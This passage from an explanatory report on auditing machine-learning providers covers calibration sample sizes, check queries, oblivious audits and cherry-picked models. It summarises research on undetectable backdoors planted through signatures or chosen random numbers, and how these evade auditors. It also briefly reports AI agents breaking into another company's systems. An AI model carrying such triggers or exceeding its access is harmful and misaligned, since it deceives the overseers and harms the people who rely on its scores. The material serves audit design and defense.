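An auditor with no particular suspicion can test many groups at once. With 1,000 groups, at least one test is more likely to go wrong by chance, so each test has to be stricter. Replacing 2,000 with 2,000,000 in the formula keeps the chance of any mistake at 0.001 and nearly doubles the requirement, from 170 to about 320 cases per group. A random sample of about 32,000 would then include roughly enough cases from every group that makes up at least 1% of the population. This holds only if the auditor lists the groups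 before looking at the results, and the audit can still miss a problem in a group that nobody listed.

Some comparisons between groups don't require outcomes. The fairness version in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* compares how often a model gives each of two groups a positive decision. Its error bound is $4e^{-2n\delta^2}$, where $n$ is now the number of cases from the smaller group, and a model that passes has a true difference of at most $t + 4\delta$. An auditor could use it to compare how often our lender sends two groups to review, which would reveal a large difference within days instead of years. But the difference might be justified if the model predicts worse for one group, and the auditor would need outcomes to check that.

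The number of cases needed also depends on how the auditor measures calibration. One measure is the distance between the scores and the nearest perfectly calibrated ones. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (2024) proves that two other measures need more cases than this one, because detecting an error half as large takes more than four times as many. Another measure is how much users could gain by adjusting the scores. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* shows that the cases needed for it are at most roughly proportional to the VC dimension, which describes how flexible the allowed adjustments are. If users only make adjustments that keep the scores in the same order, this dimension is 1 and the audit needs few cases. The audit becomes impossible if users may make any gradual adjustment.

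### Each audit uses up its data

The provider has to see the audit cases to prove its model's outputs on them, so it could tailor its next model to those cases if they were reused. A lender that retrains its model every month and has each version audited would need 12 × 170 = 2,040 new labelled members of the group each year. If it receives 20,000 applications a year and the group is 1% of applicants, only 200 applications come from the group.

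*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* mentions two ways to avoid collecting new data for every audit. The first is secure multi-party computation, in which the auditor and the provider compute the result together without showing each other their data. This adds computation, and a provider that gets many results on the same hidden cases may still learn something about them. The second is to audit the model continuously on its users' cases. OATH, one of the nine schemes, does this for fairness by giving the auditor commitments to users' queries and the model's answers, which the auditor can check later.

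*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) tries to assess how well a model will do on new cases without using test data. The method makes several small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much worse the model gets on its training data. Models whose performance barely drops tend to do better on new cases. In the paper's experiments, the method exposed some overfitted and secretly altered models that test accuracy had missed. The proof took 89 minutes for a standard image classifier, while proving the whole training run step by step would have taken an estimated 118,671 hours.

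However, Tan and colleagues assume that somebody has authenticated the training data, so their guarantee does not cover a provider that forges it. Their measure predicts how well the model performs in general and was not designed to find a small group for which the model's confidence is 30 points too low, so it could at most supplement a calibration audit.

### Who supplies the answers

Calibration cannot be measured without true answers. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) imagines two worlds in which a model receives the same files and reports the same scores. The true answers differ, so the scores are calibrated in one world and far off in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can show which world is the real one. Asking a second AI model to judge the scores doesn't help either, unless that model has reliable answers of its own.

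A lender has already seen the outcomes in its own loan records and probably trained on them. The auditor could instead get records of other companies' loans from a credit agency. The lender may not have seen these, but the borrowers could differ from its own applicants, which would make them the wrong population to sample. The auditor could also wait for the outcomes of loans to people who apply after the commitment. This is the cleanest solution, but if the loans run for three years, the result may arrive after the lender has replaced the model.

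The missing outcomes of refused applicants are a harder problem. If the lender lowers a group's confidence scores and many people in that group give up during the review, the audit will have the fewest outcomes for the group it most needs to check. A regulator could require the lender to approve a small random share of applicants whatever their scores. Some of these loans would default, but the auditor needs only a few hundred such loans, and if the group's scores are much too low, most of its loans will be repaid.

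In medicine, the labels are often wrong. Suppose a model that chooses between two diagnoses is right 94% of the time and reports 94% confidence, but 5% of the audit labels are mistaken. If the mistakes are random, the model's predictions match 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05 = 89.6% of the labels. The model looks overconfident by 4.4 points, which could be enough for an honest company to fail the audit. The auditor can have several doctors independently label a sample to estimate how many labels are wrong, then correct for the errors.

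### After the audit

Everything above assumes that new cases come from the population the auditor sampled. A lender's model that passes an audit in a good year may become badly overconfident in a recession, even if its weights don't change.

Wang proposes giving each audit an expiry date, found by dividing the additional error the auditor can tolerate by the speed at which calibration drifts. If a model's calibration error is 2 points at the audit, the limit is 5 points, and the error grows by half a point a month, the result is valid for six months. However, the auditor has to estimate the speed from earlier years, and the error doesn't grow steadily in a recession. A sequential test like the one described for prediction sets is safer, because the auditor can update it whenever a new outcome arrives. For three-year loans, though, even this test would detect the drift late, and the auditor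 might have to rely on early signs such as missed payments in the first few months.

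## Which manipulations an auditor can detect, by level of access

Whether an auditor can detect manipulation depends on what the provider has to reveal. Some auditors see only a model's outputs. Others also get proofs that one committed model produced them, or the weights, or the training code and data. A provider can easily fool an auditor who sees only outputs, and a few manipulations can go undetected even with full disclosure.

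### Answers meant only for the auditor

A provider can use one model to answer the auditor and another to serve its customers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, note that regulators must currently announce an audit in advance, which gives the provider time to prepare. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a case Reuters reported in 2025, in which Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search its public ad library for scam ads. Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the ads that came up, which was cheaper than checking all its ads.

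A model's owner may need to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose a regulator allows the share of applicants sent to review to differ by 5 points between two groups, and our lender's true difference is 6 points. If the auditor submits 200 applications from each group, the lender only has to change two answers. In general, it must change at least $(|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$ answers, where $d$ is the true difference, $\varepsilon$ the allowed difference and $n_{\min}$ the number of queries from the smaller group.

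Manipulation-proof auditing, a framework by Yan and Zhang, limits what a provider can change after the audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, describe how it works. The provider declares what type of model it uses. It may later switch to another model of that type, but only one that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. The auditor therefore keeps asking until

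$$\max_{h,\,h'} |\mu(h)-\mu(h')| < \varepsilon ,$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are any two models of the declared type that fit all the answers, and $\mu$ is the property the auditor measures.

This works well for simple models. Suppose the lender approves everyone above a cut-off, and there are 100 possible cut-offs. The auditor can find the cut-off in at most seven queries by halving the remaining range each time. After that, the lender can't treat anyone differently without contradicting an earlier answer. But if the lender's model can fit any pattern of answers, the lender can change how it treats everyone the auditor didn't ask about. For such models, Godinot and colleagues prove that no way of choosing queries beats random sampling. Many modern models are nearly this flexible.

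Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the auditor some labelled examples, and the auditor distrusts a provider whose answers disagree with too many of the labels. The examples have to be private, because a provider that knows them can pick answers that look both fair and plausible whenever such answers exist. If the provider doesn't know them, its best option is to change as few of its model's real answers as possible and hope that the auditor still accepts its error rate.

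This defence does not work against our lender. A provider that fakes fairness may have to give the auditor less accurate answers, which the auditor can detect by checking them against labels. A lender that has lowered its confidence scores for a group can fool the auditor by reporting the honest scores, which match outcomes better than the scores its customers get. To detect this, the auditor needs to know which scores customers actually received.

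### Check queries

A check query, or canary, is a query whose proper answer the auditor already knows. Suppose the provider alters $m$ of its $n$ answers and the auditor includes $k$ check queries. According to Godinot and colleagues, the chance of catching the provider is

$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^k ,$$

where $q$ is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check query. If it alters 5% of its answers and never recognises a check query, 60 of them catch it with probability $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95%. If it recognises a fifth of them, this drops to 91%. If it alters only 1% of its answers and recognises none, the chance is 45%. An auditor who suspects a particular group should therefore take the check queries from that group, where the lender has altered most of the scores.

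To check confidence scores, the auditor could ask past applicants for their scores and resubmit their files. But a lender with good records can recognise a file it has already scored and repeat the old score, so $q$ may be small.

The 2026 paper also proposes an oblivious audit, in which the provider doesn't learn which answers the auditor reads. The provider and the auditor agree on a large list of cases, and the provider answers all of them and commits to the answers. The auditor then reads a random subset of the answers by private information retrieval. To read one answer, the auditor sends an encrypted row of zeros with a single 1 at that answer's position. The provider combines this row with its answers without decrypting it, and the auditor decrypts the result. With a gigabyte of stored answers, each retrieval takes about 0.12 seconds.

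The provider now has to falsify answers across the whole list. In one test on data about criminal defendants, the provider tried to hide half of a 16-point gap between racial groups. In an ordinary audit, it had to change 39 of 1,389 answers, and 50 check queries would detect the changes 68% of the time. For the oblivious audit, the paper assumes 156 changes among 2,778 answers, which raises the detection rate to 90%.

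This probably overstates the improvement. The 156 changes would remove the whole gap, but the provider only needs to remove half of it plus a margin for chance. By a rough calculation, 94 changes would give the provider an 80% chance of passing, and 50 check queries would then catch it about 75% of the time. The method also did poorly when the gap and the minority group were small. In a test on hate speech, where the minority group made up 8% of cases, 50 check queries had less than a 3% chance of catching the provider.

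Another approach is to hide the audit among ordinary requests. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026), many organisations, such as hospitals and employers, query a language model with their own real cases and share only the totals. The provider can't easily recognise these queries, but it can recruit some of the auditors. In one experiment, adding two dishonest auditors to 20 honest ones made a gap of 23 points look acceptable. The proposed remedy gives less weight to auditors whose reports don't fit their own earlier ones. With it, no moderately or very unfair model passed even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest, though the method assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate. Calibration audits could use the same approach, since the number of cases, the sum of the scores and the number of correct predictions in each bin can also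 be added up across auditors.

### Looking inside the model

An auditor might also look for signs of manipulation in the model's internal values. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to have the opposite prediction but about the same confidence. A second network tries to distinguish real responses from swapped ones. Its score is the probability that it rates a swapped response as more suspicious than a real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

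With predictions alone, the result stayed at about 0.50, however many queries the auditor made. On average, access to the logit added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first 0.05, and the middle layer almost nothing. With everything visible, the result was about 0.69, which is far too unreliable a basis for accusing a lender over one applicant. For estimating a fairness gap, however, more queries usually helped much more than more access.

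Proofs of inference address swapped responses better because they tie each response to its input. If the lender has to prove every customer's score against the same public commitment it uses for the audit, it also can't use a different model for the audit.

Outside investigators often get much less access than this. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions, and they couldn't query the main model involved.

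### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Testing a committed model on fresh cases, as in the previous section, doesn't find a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the output only when the input contains a secret trigger.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that buys its loan model from an outside company. The company can then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which tells them how to change a few insignificant digits of the loan amount so that the model approves them. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

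$$\bigl|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\bigr| \leq \text{negl}(n) ,$$

where $h$ is a model from the honest training procedure, $\tilde h$ is one with a backdoor, and $n$ is the security setting. There are two main theorems:

- **Outputs only.** Any training procedure allows a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by querying the model. This assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.
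- **Full access to the weights.** For certain networks with one hidden layer, a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. This assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or about finding hidden patterns in random data are infeasible to solve.

The first construction uses digital signatures. The altered network treats some digits of the input as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the network returns whatever answer the attacker has encoded in the input, and otherwise it behaves like the original. Since nobody can forge a signature without the private key, an auditor can send millions of queries without ever triggering the backdoor. But someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures.

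This theorem covers scores as well as labels. It is formally stated for models that output a number from −1 to 1, which corresponds to a probability from 0 to 100%. The attacker can push the output to either end of that range. The proof doesn't depend on which value the network returns, so the same method could make it output 76.9%.

The second construction hides the backdoor in the random numbers used to initialize training. One of the networks computes many random features of the form $\cos(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i))$ and adds them up with learned weights. The attacker chooses the vectors $g_i$ so that they look random, but adding a secret vector to the input shifts every angle by about half a turn. This reverses the sign of every cosine, and so of the sum. The theorem is about the label, but a score computed from the same sum changes too. If the sum is 1.8, the softmax confidence in "repays"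 is 85.8%, and reversing the sign lowers it to 14.2%.

A company can manipulate a model through its choice of random numbers while running the prescribed training on the prescribed data, so its proof of training would still be valid. Revealing the random numbers doesn't help the auditor, because no efficient test can distinguish them from honestly chosen ones. To prevent this manipulation, someone other than the company has to choose the numbers, or the company and the auditor have to generate them together.

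These theorems are less informative about large models in use today. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the full-access result applies only to single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and that it was not tested on any real architecture. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to any training method, but only if honest developers also scramble their finished models with a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. An auditor could refuse to certify scrambled models.

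Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a backdoor in some deep networks is hard to detect even for an auditor with unlimited computing power. The result requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers not stretch or shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers. The backdoor is a secret vector that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output, so a borrower who knew it could submit a very different file and get nearly the same score. If the first layer compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ numbers, even the best test gains an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 inputs and 100 numbers, that is about 10%. They also note that one of the 2022 constructions gives the attacker no real advantage,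 because outsiders can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

An undetectable backdoor must leave ordinary inputs almost entirely unaffected, so it can't lower the confidence of everyone in a certain age group and postcode. To lower our applicant's score, the lender would have to put the trigger in their file. The applicant could discover this by comparing the original application with the input that the lender committed to, but might dismiss a change of a few cents as a rounding error. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) showed that triggers can also target the confidence of language models.

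### Removing a trigger without finding it

A user may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. A little extra training doesn't reliably work, since the 2022 paper shows how to rewrite any network so that ordinary training steps leave it unchanged. The paper instead suggests averaging the outputs over several noisy copies of the input, as in the defence against altered images described earlier. This works if the noise is much larger than the trigger, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger. The attacker can also corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen target, so that the average is wrong too.

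Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, avoid this problem by querying the model on random inputs that need not be near the original. Suppose the true chance of repayment rises in a straight line with an applicant's points. The chance at 50 points is then the average of the chances at 40 and 60, or at 35 and 65. A user can query many such pairs and take the median of their averages. The model never sees the applicant's own file, so a trigger in it has no effect, and a few corrupted answers elsewhere barely matter. (The paper's actual method is more careful about how it chooses the inputs.)

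The guarantee holds for any model, but only if the true answers follow a simple pattern, such as a straight line or a polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If the true chances are 60% at 40 points, 82% at 50 and 90% at 60, averaging the values at 40 and 60 gives 75% at 50 points, and the lender sends a good applicant to review. Anyone who uses such a method should therefore check the calibration of the new scores.

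### Choosing among honest models

A lender can also get the score it wants without altering a model, because many models predict about equally well overall but disagree about individuals. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compare two ways to exploit this disagreement, which they call hard manipulation and soft manipulation.

In hard manipulation, the provider edits a finished model. A model made of many decision trees scores a person by adding up one number from each tree. If there are enough of these numbers, the provider can change them so that one person's total moves and everyone else's stays the same. On four standard datasets, Chou and colleagues could reverse every individual decision but one, while keeping the model's average squared error within 1% of a good model's. An auditor can't detect the edit by querying the model, but one with the training code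 and data can, because rerunning the code produces the unedited model.

In soft manipulation, the provider trains many models in ordinary ways and keeps the one it prefers. Suppose equally good models give our applicant 81% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points. About 37% of them put the applicant below 80%. If their scores vary independently, a provider that trains ten models has a 99% chance of finding one that sends the applicant to review.

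Chou and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on each dataset and kept those with a squared error within 1% of a good reference model's. The table gives the share of people for whom at least one of these models reversed the reference model's decision. The last column counts only models that also met other requirements, including good calibration and similar treatment of protected groups.

| Dataset | People tested | Models within 1% | Reversible decisions | With further requirements |
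|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 1,899 | 56 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Criminal defendants | 563 | 275 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Income | 9,761 | 90 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| German credit | 200 | 26 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

Full access to a model doesn't let an auditor detect manipulation that consists only of choosing that model over others. The model's code and data are genuine, and rerunning them produces exactly the same model. The rejected models needn't appear in the files the auditor gets.

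Roth and colleagues' procedure for reconciling two models, described earlier, helps only partly. On the criminal defendant data, 31% of reversed decisions remained after reconciliation when the manipulator had picked the second model, compared with 7.5% when it was chosen at random.

The most direct remedy is pre-registration, in which the lender commits before training to a list of the models it will try, the settings and random numbers for each, and the rule for picking the winner. An auditor with the code and data can then rerun the search and check that the rule selects the model in use. The lender could still search in secret first, then register a plan that leads to its favourite model. To prevent this, the auditor could supply the random numbers after registration, or the winner could be chosen using data that doesn't exist at the time of registration.

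Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, and found that none of the areas these cover requires pre-registration. They consider pre-registration easy for one-off analyses, such as expert evidence in court, but often unsuitable for products that companies keep changing. For such products, they recommend keeping dated versions, so that a court can assess a disputed decision using the version of the model that made it. A public commitment to each version would stop the lender from picking a new model after our applicant complains, but not from choosing in advance the model that gives a whole group the lowest scores.

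### What reveals each manipulation

The table lists the main ways to manipulate a confidence score and what an auditor needs to detect each of them.

| Manipulation | Access the auditor needs | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited score | Outputs and a commitment to the model | A failed or missing proof of inference for the reported score; for later edits, the original commitment to the score |
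| Hidden rescaling | Outputs and a commitment that includes the temperature | A proof that ends at the score instead of the logits; if everyone gets the same bad temperature, a calibration test on fresh outcomes |
| Lowered confidence in a group | Outputs of the committed model | Fresh outcomes for enough members of that group |
| Discarded feature | The data that the lender left out | A competing model that uses the feature and has a clearly lower squared error |
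| Cherry-picked model | Training code, data and a search plan registered in advance | A rerun in which the registered rule selects a different model |
| Triggered change | Possibly none that is enough, even with weights, code and data | The original input next to the altered one; random numbers from the auditor can prevent backdoors planted through the provider's own |
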